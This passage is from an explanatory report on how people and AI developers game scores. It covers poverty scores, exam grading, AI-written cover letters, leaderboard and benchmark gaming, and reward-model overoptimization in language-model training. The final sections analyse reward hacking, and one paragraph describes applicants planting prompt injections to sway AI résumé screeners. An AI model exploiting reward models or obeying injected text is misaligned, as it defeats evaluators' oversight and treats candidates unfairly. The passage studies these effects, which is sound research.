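Few evaluators can pay hundreds of people to change their behavior, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, 13 of them experts in relevant fields, to guess how much a typical Kenyan would change each behavior when paid. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. The guesses also understated how much costs differed between features. For seven features used in the rules for income and intelligence, the implied costs differed by a factor of about 1.5, while the measured costs differed by a factor of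 about 100.

Even so, in simulations based on the measured costs, a committed rule for income that used the guesses achieved about four fifths of the improvement possible with the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses gave no improvement but did almost no harm.

The researchers also simulated an evaluator who ignores how hard each feature is to manipulate and keeps refitting the rule to the latest data. After about four rounds, this evaluator did nearly as well as one with a committed rule. Further refitting made the rule worse, and when predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule. Excluding the features that were easiest to manipulate was also unreliable. It reduced gaming but discarded useful information, and sometimes Lasso selected none of the remaining features.

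### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombian officials began to interview households and give each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance, and later for other programs. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores at this cutoff when local officials received the formula. Gaming moved scores down because families needed a low score to qualify.

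The timing allows a rare comparison of a score before and after disclosure. Camacho and Conover (2010), in a longer working version, use records for about 18 million people. The central government gave officials the formula sometime after July 1997. The records show no clear jump at 47 before 1998, but from then on a growing excess of families scored just low enough to qualify. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, show a smooth distribution, so changes in the economy are unlikely to explain the excess.

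Of the two models, only strategic classification predicts this bunching. But its standard version assumes that the person being scored does the gaming, and in Colombia much of the evidence points to local officials. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people in families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31.

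A score of 31 is 16 points lower than it needs to be to qualify. In the running example, nobody goes further than the cutoff requires, but an official who has invented one set of answers can copy it to thousands of families with little extra effort, however low the score it produces. Moving the cutoff would do little to stop this. The same answers would still have qualified if the government had lowered it from 47 to 40.

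Camacho and Conover model the officials' incentives with a different cost function. A politician gains votes by lowering families' scores but risks exposure, and the cost rises with the square of the share of families whose scores the politician lowers, not with the size of each change. As their model predicts, the jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. When competitiveness was one standard deviation higher, the jump was 0.18 standard deviations larger. The jump also seems to have been smaller where newspapers and community organizations watched politicians more closely.

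Politicians had also exploited the system before they knew the formula, through the interviews. Many voters at first believed that an interview alone was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the 1997 elections. A forecaster who looked only for changes in scores would have missed this.

### New York's exit exams

High school students in New York have to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The main passing mark is 65 out of 100, and a mark of 55 used to be enough for a lesser diploma. For many years, teachers graded the exams of students at their own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010.

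They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the passing marks and compared its predictions with the number of students at each score near the marks. Fewer students than predicted scored just below the marks, and more scored at or just above them. They estimate that teachers inflated 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or 5.7% of all exams. Andrews (2016), in a Stanford summary of the research, reports that students were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 on the history exam.

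Teachers raised scores that were up to about five points short and left lower ones alone, which closely matches the idea of a limited reach. In math and science, where they could add one point at a time, almost all the inflated scores landed exactly on the passing mark. In English, an extra mark on an essay typically added four points to the final score, so the inflated scores landed between 65 and 68. An English score of 60 needed two extra marks, and teachers seem to have been more reluctant to raise it. Their reach therefore depended on the number of grading changes needed as well as the number of points.

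If all teachers had the same reach, they would have inflated every score in this range. Instead they inflated fewer than half, and the share ranged from 24% at the school at the 10th percentile to 56% at the 90th. This resembles the version of the running example in which only half the agents can game, and correcting the cutoff has the same drawback. If the state had raised the passing mark from 65 to 70 and teachers had continued to inflate 44% of the scores just below it, students who deserved less than 65 would no longer have passed, but 56% of those who deserved between 65 and 69 would have failed. With similar numbers of students in the two ranges, total errors would have risen.

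The state reduced the opportunity for gaming instead. It had required schools to grade math and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64, which gave teachers a chance to add the points a student was missing. In 2011 it told schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just short, and inflation dropped by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools began grading the exams at central locations, and the inflation disappeared.

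Both models predict more gaming when a higher score is worth more, but a forecaster would have to know whose gain motivates the gaming. Dee and colleagues found no sign that pressure on schools led teachers to inflate exam scores. Teachers inflated 60% of the scores just below the passing marks before federal and city authorities began to judge schools by exam results, and 42% afterward. Schools that had missed their federal targets inflated about the same share of scores as schools that had met them (44.1% and 43.8%). Dee and colleagues argue that many teachers inflated scores simply to help their students. This would also explain why teachers inflated fewer scores to 55 as that mark came to count for less toward graduation.

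The inflated scores also affected students' later outcomes, which neither basic model allows for. Raising a student's score over the passing mark increased the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also reduced the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because some students moved on without learning the introductory material.

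### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

People can game a score without changing it enough to matter much. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) studied an Indonesian government census of 25 million households, which collected information for deciding who should receive aid. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards. In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions than households elsewhere, but the difference later faded. Television sales did not change, and neither did reported or actual ownership of SIM cards.

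People apparently hid televisions from the survey but kept buying them. This fits Hardt and colleagues' extended model, in which agents have several ways to change a feature and choose the easiest. Lying about a television is much easier than going without one. Neither model predicts that the effect would fade, because in both, agents respond once to a fixed rule.

How much such lying distorts the allocation of aid depends on who lies as well as how many do. Suppose that owning a television adds 2 points to a household's score, that 4% of households hide one, and that 5% of households are within 2 points of qualifying. If hiding is equally common at every score, 0.2% of all households (4% of that 5%) will wrongly qualify. If households hide a television only when doing so makes them qualify, 4% of all households will wrongly qualify.

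The first result is closer to Hennessy and Goodhart's model, and strategic classification predicts the second. Households that don't know the formula or their own score can't tell whether they are close to the cutoff, so the smaller figure is more plausible for them. Officials who know both the formula and the scores could produce the larger figure.

### How exact people's responses are

The Kenyan participants who saw only an offer fell far short of the exact best responses that both models assume. Across all offers, 61% of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the direction the hidden rule penalized. Among participants who saw the formula, 75% of the changes went in the direction it rewarded, although most of these estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

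The rule in the offer for high earners rewarded making calls and penalized sending texts. Participants who had to guess the rule made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 13 more texts per week, while those who saw it made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts. None of these changes was clearly distinguishable from chance, but they suggest that hiding a rule can make people game it in the wrong direction, not just game it less. Neither model can predict this without information about what people believe the rule to be.

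Even the participants who saw the formula had help understanding it. In focus groups, the researchers found that people struggled with decimals and complicated arithmetic, so they rounded the numbers and described a payment of 0.3 shillings per text as 3 shillings for every 10 texts. They also added sliders to the calculator so that people could try different amounts of each behavior. An evaluator who publishes only the formula should expect less accurate responses.

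*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* relaxes the assumption that people respond exactly, which spreads the predicted spike at a cutoff over the nearby accepted scores. New York's math and science exams look more like the exact version, with scores piled up on the passing mark itself. In Colombia, the suspicious scores were concentrated between 35 and 47, which is closer to the version with imperfect responses, although copied answers could produce the same pattern. In both places, the people who changed the scores knew the formula and could see how far each score was from the cutoff. New York's students could not have aimed so precisely, because only graders had the charts that converted raw marks into final scores.

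Small misunderstandings can reverse the advice about where to put a cutoff. In the running example, suppose half the agents think the cutoff is one unit lower than it is, and the other half think it is one unit higher:

| Published cutoff | Error if agents know the cutoff | Error if they misjudge it by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 5% |
| 8 | 0% | 15% |

With a cutoff of 6, agents who believe it is 5 stop at 5 and fail. Those who believe it is 7 move to 7 if their true feature is above 5, so the only agents wrongly accepted are half of those between 5 and 6. With a cutoff of 8, many qualified agents fail because they stop at 7 or think the cutoff is out of reach. An evaluator who raised the cutoff from 6 to 8, believing that everyone understood it, would triple the error.

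A numerical score is less sensitive to such mistakes. Suppose the slope of the naive formula is 0.5, but half the agents think it is 0.25 and half think it is 0.75. With quadratic costs they push by 1 and 3 instead of 2, so the average push and the Goodhart bias do not change. Lowering the intercept by 1 still corrects the average score, but leaves an added squared error of 0.25. The added error was the same when half the agents could not game at all, because differences in beliefs affect the score in the same way as differences in the ability to game.

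Björkegren and colleagues point out that if people dislike risk, uncertainty about the slopes also makes them game less. An evaluator could exploit this by keeping the rule vague, but that would defeat the main purpose of disclosure, which is to let people know how the evaluator judges them.

### Testing both models with the same costs

None of the studies in Kenya, Colombia, New York and Indonesia fits both models to the same data. Each involved either a reward that rose with the score or a cutoff, so the evidence for smooth responses and for bunching comes from different people with different ways of gaming. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference in behavior is due to the reward, as the models imply, and how much to the setting.

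The Kenyan cost estimates could help distinguish the two models. If changing a feature by x costs cx²/2, a person will change it by up to √(2V/c) to win a prize of V for reaching a cutoff. For a prize of 100 shillings, the estimates imply a maximum change of about 76 texts sent or 20 calls made per week. People should also differ less in their response to a cutoff than to a payment for each unit, because halving c doubles the response to a per-unit payment but raises the maximum change for a cutoff by a factor of only 1.41.

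An experimenter could pay some participants for each call and offer others a prize for reaching a set number of calls. If the first group's responses to the payment correctly predicted the most calls the second group would make to win the prize, an evaluator could use a pilot study of a numerical score to set a cutoff.

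## Applying the models when AI systems do the gaming

Every extra call cost the Kenyan participants time and money, which limited how far they went. AI can remove much of that limit. A job applicant can get a tailored cover letter from a chatbot in seconds. A developer can adjust an AI model until it does well on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. A training process can also change a model to raise a score without anyone deciding to game it. The basic models suit some of these cases better than others:

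| Case | Agent | What plays the part of manipulation cost | How well the basic models fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person games a score with an AI tool | The person | Time, effort and subscription fees | Fairly well, with a lower cost, though the tool may help some people more than others |
| A developer tunes a model to a benchmark | The developer | Staff time, computing power and lost usefulness elsewhere | Partly, because tuning may also improve the model, and luck affects its score |
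| A training process optimizes a model for a reward score | The training process, which has no interests of its own | Any penalty the developer sets for moving away from the starting model | Poorly, because training changes how good the answers are |

### When gaming becomes ten times cheaper

Suppose an AI tool cuts everyone's manipulation costs in the running example to a tenth. Under the naive formula, agents raise the feature by 20 instead of 2, and the Goodhart bias rises from 1 to 10. The evaluator can correct every score by lowering the intercept from 2 to −8. Under a cutoff, the reach rises from 2 to 20, and the evaluator can remove all errors by moving the cutoff from 8 to 26. In both models, the evaluator can still correct fully for gaming if costs fall equally for everyone and the evaluator knows by how much.

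After that correction, each agent's gaming cost is higher, even though a push of a given size has a tenth of its old cost. Under the formula, the cost per agent rises from 0.5 points to 5, because each agent pushes ten times as far and cost grows with the square of the push. Under a cutoff of 26, every qualified agent has to game to be accepted. The average cost is 1.8 for an acceptance worth 2, compared with 0.5 under the old costs and a cutoff of 8.

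The full correction also requires a feature with no ceiling, and many features have one. Suppose nobody can display more than 10. At a slope of 0.5, every agent displays 10, so the formula gives everyone the same score. The added squared error is 2.08, the same as if the evaluator had ignored the feature. Lowering the slope to about 0.1 recovers some information, because agents then inflate the feature by only 4, and those with true features below 6 still display different values. But the error only falls to 1.58.

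The ceiling does even more harm when the evaluator uses a cutoff. Any agent can reach 10 at a cost of at most 1, so every cutoff up to 10 admits everybody. The evaluator does best by rejecting everyone, which misclassifies 40% of agents. A lottery does slightly better. If the chance of acceptance rises by 5 percentage points for each unit displayed above 2, nobody gains by gaming, and the error falls to 32%.

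An AI tool may also help only some agents. In the version of the running example where half the agents cannot game, suppose that costs fall to a tenth for the other half and that the feature has no ceiling:

| Rule, with the intercept corrected | Original cost | A tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-data slope | Slope 0.5, added error 0.25 | Slope 0.5, added error 25 |
| Refitted | Slope 0.455, added error 0.188 | Slope 0.187, added error 1.30 |
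| Committed | Slope 0.426, added error 0.177 | Slope 0.153, added error 1.22 |

Keeping the clean-data slope is now twelve times worse than ignoring the feature. Even the committed rule loses 59% of what the feature could contribute, up from 8.5%. Refitting to the latest data no longer settles on a slope. The slope swings between about 0.05 and 0.45 because each steep slope causes so much gaming that the next regression nearly drops the feature, which makes the feature informative again.

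For yes-or-no decisions, the smallest possible error rises from 10% to 30% if the feature is capped at 10. The best cutoff is then 6, which admits every unqualified agent who can game. Without a cap, a cutoff of 26 reduces the error to 20% but rejects every qualified agent who cannot game.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, an employer hires a fixed share of applicants after seeing each one's credentials and a report, such as a cover letter, that applicants can inflate. As applicants come to differ more in how easily they can inflate the report, the best hiring rule gets closer to ranking them by credentials alone. Frankel and Kartik had found a similar result for linear rules, but Qian and Yu's proof covers every possible rule, including lotteries.

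Improving everyone's gaming ability equally may not have this effect. If gaming ability is spread evenly between k and k + 1, raising k makes everyone better at gaming but leaves the differences between them unchanged. If it is spread evenly between 1 and k + 1, the differences grow with k and the reports become worthless. The proof assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality among people with the same credentials. It also requires ability to spread out across the whole population. In the running example, half the agents never game, so some information survives.

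Qian and Yu also find that an employer who ignores applicants' costs may keep asking for reports that no longer affect whom it hires. Applicants can then spend almost the full value of the job on these reports, much as qualified agents do under the cutoff of 26. Qian and Yu recommend a rule that admits people with strong credentials without a report and lets a few others qualify by meeting a demanding report requirement.

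### Job applications written with language models

Cover letters took much less effort to write after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies how this affected hiring on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. The data cover 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes a proposal with one click.

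The researchers had a language model grade proposals from 0 to 18 on nine questions, such as whether the worker had understood the task. Tailoring to the job counted twice as much as general quality, and a proposal nearly identical to the worker's others got no marks for tailoring.

| | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
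| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among workers hired | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Proposals written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average. The standard deviation of scores grew by more than half, which suggests that workers gamed unequally, since equal gains would have raised scores without spreading them out. Only 14% of applications submitted after ChatGPT's release used the site's tool, although workers may have written others with ChatGPT itself.

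Neither basic model explains why proposals were informative before gaming. Both assume that a feature has a true value, which gaming distorts. But workers typically spent only a minute or two on a proposal, and employers had no use for the text itself. Galdin and Silbert rely instead on Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling, in which an action that takes effort reveals ability because able people find it easier. If a tool lets everyone write equally good proposals with the same small effort, the proposals no longer reveal anything. Making gaming easier can therefore destroy information even when nobody gains an unfair advantage. Subtracting the average inflation works for a feature that has a true value, but not for one that was informative only because it was hard to produce.

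To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers fitted a signaling model to data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers were no worse off overall, because average wages fell by 5%. The simulation assumes a complete loss of the signal, so these figures don't measure the actual change in the market.

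Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) isolated the effect of the site's tool by comparing workers whose membership plans included it with workers whose plans did not. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it most helped workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared.

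Employers could not see who had used the tool. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with it, but also by 36% for letters written without it, so workers who did their own tailoring got less credit for it. Agents who cannot game lose credit in the same way when an evaluator flattens the slope. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarize their past jobs and reviews and are harder to fake. The link between these scores and callbacks strengthened by 22%.

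Refitting would produce both changes, but not this quickly. The link with tailoring weakened within a month, and most employers on the site hire too rarely to learn from the results. Many probably realized that letters had become easier to write. Because no employer published a rule and nobody measured how much less effort writing took, the data confirm the direction of the effect the models predict but can't be used to test its size. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the months they studied.

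Losing one feature matters less when an evaluator has others. Columbia Business School reports experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improve weaker applicants' letters most, but do not get them more interviews, because the gains are mainly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters.

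Employers also increasingly use AI to read applications. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven language models write cover letters for 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, and nine of those models score them. The scores depended on which model wrote the letter. In the worst combination, weaker candidates using a favored model displaced about 2 of every 25 strong candidates using a disfavored one. Letters from the small models that people can run free on their own laptops did worst. Universal access to AI therefore does not make everyone equally good at gaming. The preferences shrank considerably when the evaluating models also saw the candidates' CVs.

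Applicants can also write text aimed at the AI that screens their résumés. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested self-promotional text that adds no qualifications but is meant to influence the model. It worked well when few candidates used it and stopped working when most did. This is expected, because a ranking doesn't change when everyone games it equally.

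### Developers and benchmarks

AI developers have strong reasons to want high benchmark scores, which influence customers, investors and the press. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site rates each model from these votes. The researchers analyzed 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

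"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes, let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. In a simulation, testing ten versions and publishing the best raised the expected rating by about 100 points.

A developer can raise its published score without changing any feature by testing several equally good versions and reporting only the best result. If chance variation in the scores follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 scores will on average be 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 27 about 2.0. The first few extra versions add the most inflation. Both basic models leave this out because their agents know exactly what features they will display. An evaluator could subtract the expected inflation if it knew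 how many versions each developer had tried. Singh and colleagues recommend a simpler remedy: publish every result and limit the number of private tests.

Developers also gain by training on data from the site. In a controlled experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on a test with similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may reflect real improvement, since the data show what people ask and which answers they like. But developers do not have equal access to the data. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download together received about 30%. Unequal access changes the ranking, and applying the same correction to every score cannot restore it.

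A developer gaming a leaderboard gains most by overtaking the AI system ranked just above its own. The reward therefore resembles a cutoff that moves whenever a rival improves, which doesn't match either basic model.

Gaming is hard to separate from progress on coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, became a standard test of how well AI models do software engineering on their own. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the test as increasingly contaminated and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. A test is contaminated when its material gets into the data used to train models. This can happen by accident when developers collect text and code from the internet, in which case nobody has weighed a benefit against a manipulation cost.

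OpenAI later reported that the best models' success rate on the replacement's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI systems were improving quickly at programming, so much of this rise may be real, but the public score alone cannot show how much. An evaluator could estimate the inflation by writing new tasks of the same difficulty after the models had finished training. If a model solved 80% of the public tasks but only 65% of the new ones, about 15 points of its score would come from familiarity with the test. The new tasks would provide clean data only until developers saw them.

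Success rates also can't exceed 100%. Once every leading model scores close to that, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, just as agents who all display 10 look the same in the running example. This happens even if the models' improvement is entirely real.

### Training against a reward score

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then optimize the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The score is an imperfect measure of what people want, so optimizing for it too much can make the answers worse.

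Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were early to measure this effect systematically. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they treated one large reward model's scores as the true reward. That model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the large model's score.

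They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed

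best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α captures the initial benefit of optimization and β how quickly it fades. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The true reward starts at zero, rises and then falls. Under the first formula it peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Under the second it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

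To see what this means in practice, take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. These values are only for illustration:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. They therefore forecast the damage at higher optimization pressure, which few studies of gaming have attempted. The models were from the GPT-3 series, which is out of date, so the fitted values of α and β should not be applied to current systems. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true rewards. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

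A developer can create something like a manipulation cost by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not give a higher true reward at any given KL divergence. KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of optimization pressure, because reinforcement learning produced much more of it than best-of-n sampling did for a similar gain. The penalty may not prevent the worst outcomes either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that when extreme rewards are common enough, there is always some model with a very high reward score, a small penalty and a low true reward.

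### Why the basic models miss the rise and fall

Both basic models hold each agent's true outcome fixed, so more pressure can make the score less accurate but cannot change the outcomes. Even if part of the effort to raise the score is real improvement, outcomes don't rise and then fall as pressure grows, because each unit of effort adds the same amount to the outcome.

The true outcome peaks only if the benefit of pushing shrinks and eventually turns into harm. Suppose a push of a changes the true outcome by 0.4a − 0.1a². A push of 2 then raises the outcome by 0.4, a push of 4 leaves it unchanged, and a push of 6 lowers it by 1.2. An evaluator who had only seen pushes of up to 2 would conclude that pushing improves the outcome. With quadratic costs, the push grows in proportion to what a point of score is worth, so starting from a push of 2, doubling that worth would eliminate the gain and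 tripling it would do harm.

This could describe reinforcement learning, which changes the answers. But best-of-n sampling only selects among answers, and its true reward also rises and then falls. Another line of research explains how selection alone can have this effect.

### When selecting the highest scores backfires

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a measure as

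M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it. Optimizing means keeping only the options with the highest values of M. Whether this works depends on how common extreme errors are, which statisticians describe as the thickness of the distribution's tail.

If G and ξ both follow normal distributions, extreme errors are very rare, and the correlation between M and G among the top options falls toward zero extremely slowly. If errors follow an exponential distribution and G has an upper limit, stricter selection eventually stops raising the average G. For example, if G is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the average error is 0.1, the average G is 0.90 whether we select the top 10%, 1% or 0.1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart. With a power-law error, whose tail is much thicker, M and G can become negatively correlated among the top options. Pushing M higher then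 lowers G, which they call strong Goodhart.

They derive a rough warning from the correlation ρ between M and G across all options. With thick-tailed errors, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is about half of all options when the correlation is 0.9, and 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

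This theory takes the errors as given and does not explain where they come from. Manipulation costs can supply an explanation. Suppose agents in the running example face quadratic costs, with c spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the feature has no ceiling. At a slope of 0.5, each agent pushes by 0.5/c. A tenth of agents then push by more than 10 and a hundredth by more than 100, which is a power law. If the evaluator selects the agents with the highest scores, their average true feature rises and then falls, even though gaming changes nobody's outcome:

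| Agents selected | Average true x |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.0 |
| Top 33% | 7.1 |
| Top 24% | 6.8 |
| Top 7% | 5.6 |
| Top 1% | 5.1 |

The top third mostly have high true features, but the top 1% are the agents who can game most easily, and they are hardly better than average. The basic models can therefore produce a selected group whose quality rises and then falls as selection gets stricter, provided agents differ enough in how easily they can game. An AI tool that made gaming nearly effortless for a few people would create this kind of tail.

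The error in a measure may also depend on the true goal, as when weaker applicants gain most from AI. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that error and goal are unrelated. For normal distributions, the main conclusion still holds: in what they call the benign case, where the goal varies more than the error, pushing up the measure keeps raising the goal, even as the correlation between measure and goal disappears.

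The second example has thick-tailed errors that tend to be largest where the goal is lowest, so optimizing the measure drives the goal toward its minimum. If b measures how thin the tail is, the average goal value among options scoring above m shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1). Doubling m cuts that average to a quarter when b is 3 and to an eighth when b is 4. A thinner tail does more harm here but less when goal and error are unrelated, so knowing how common extreme errors are is not enough to predict the damage.

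Gao and colleagues used similar reasoning to interpret their own results. If the reward model's errors had been normally distributed and unrelated to the true reward, the true reward would have kept rising by a constant fraction of each point gained in score. Because it fell instead, the errors must have had a different distribution or some other process was at work. Ordinary tests of a reward model would not show which, because they measure its accuracy on typical answers, while optimization selects the rare answers with the largest errors.
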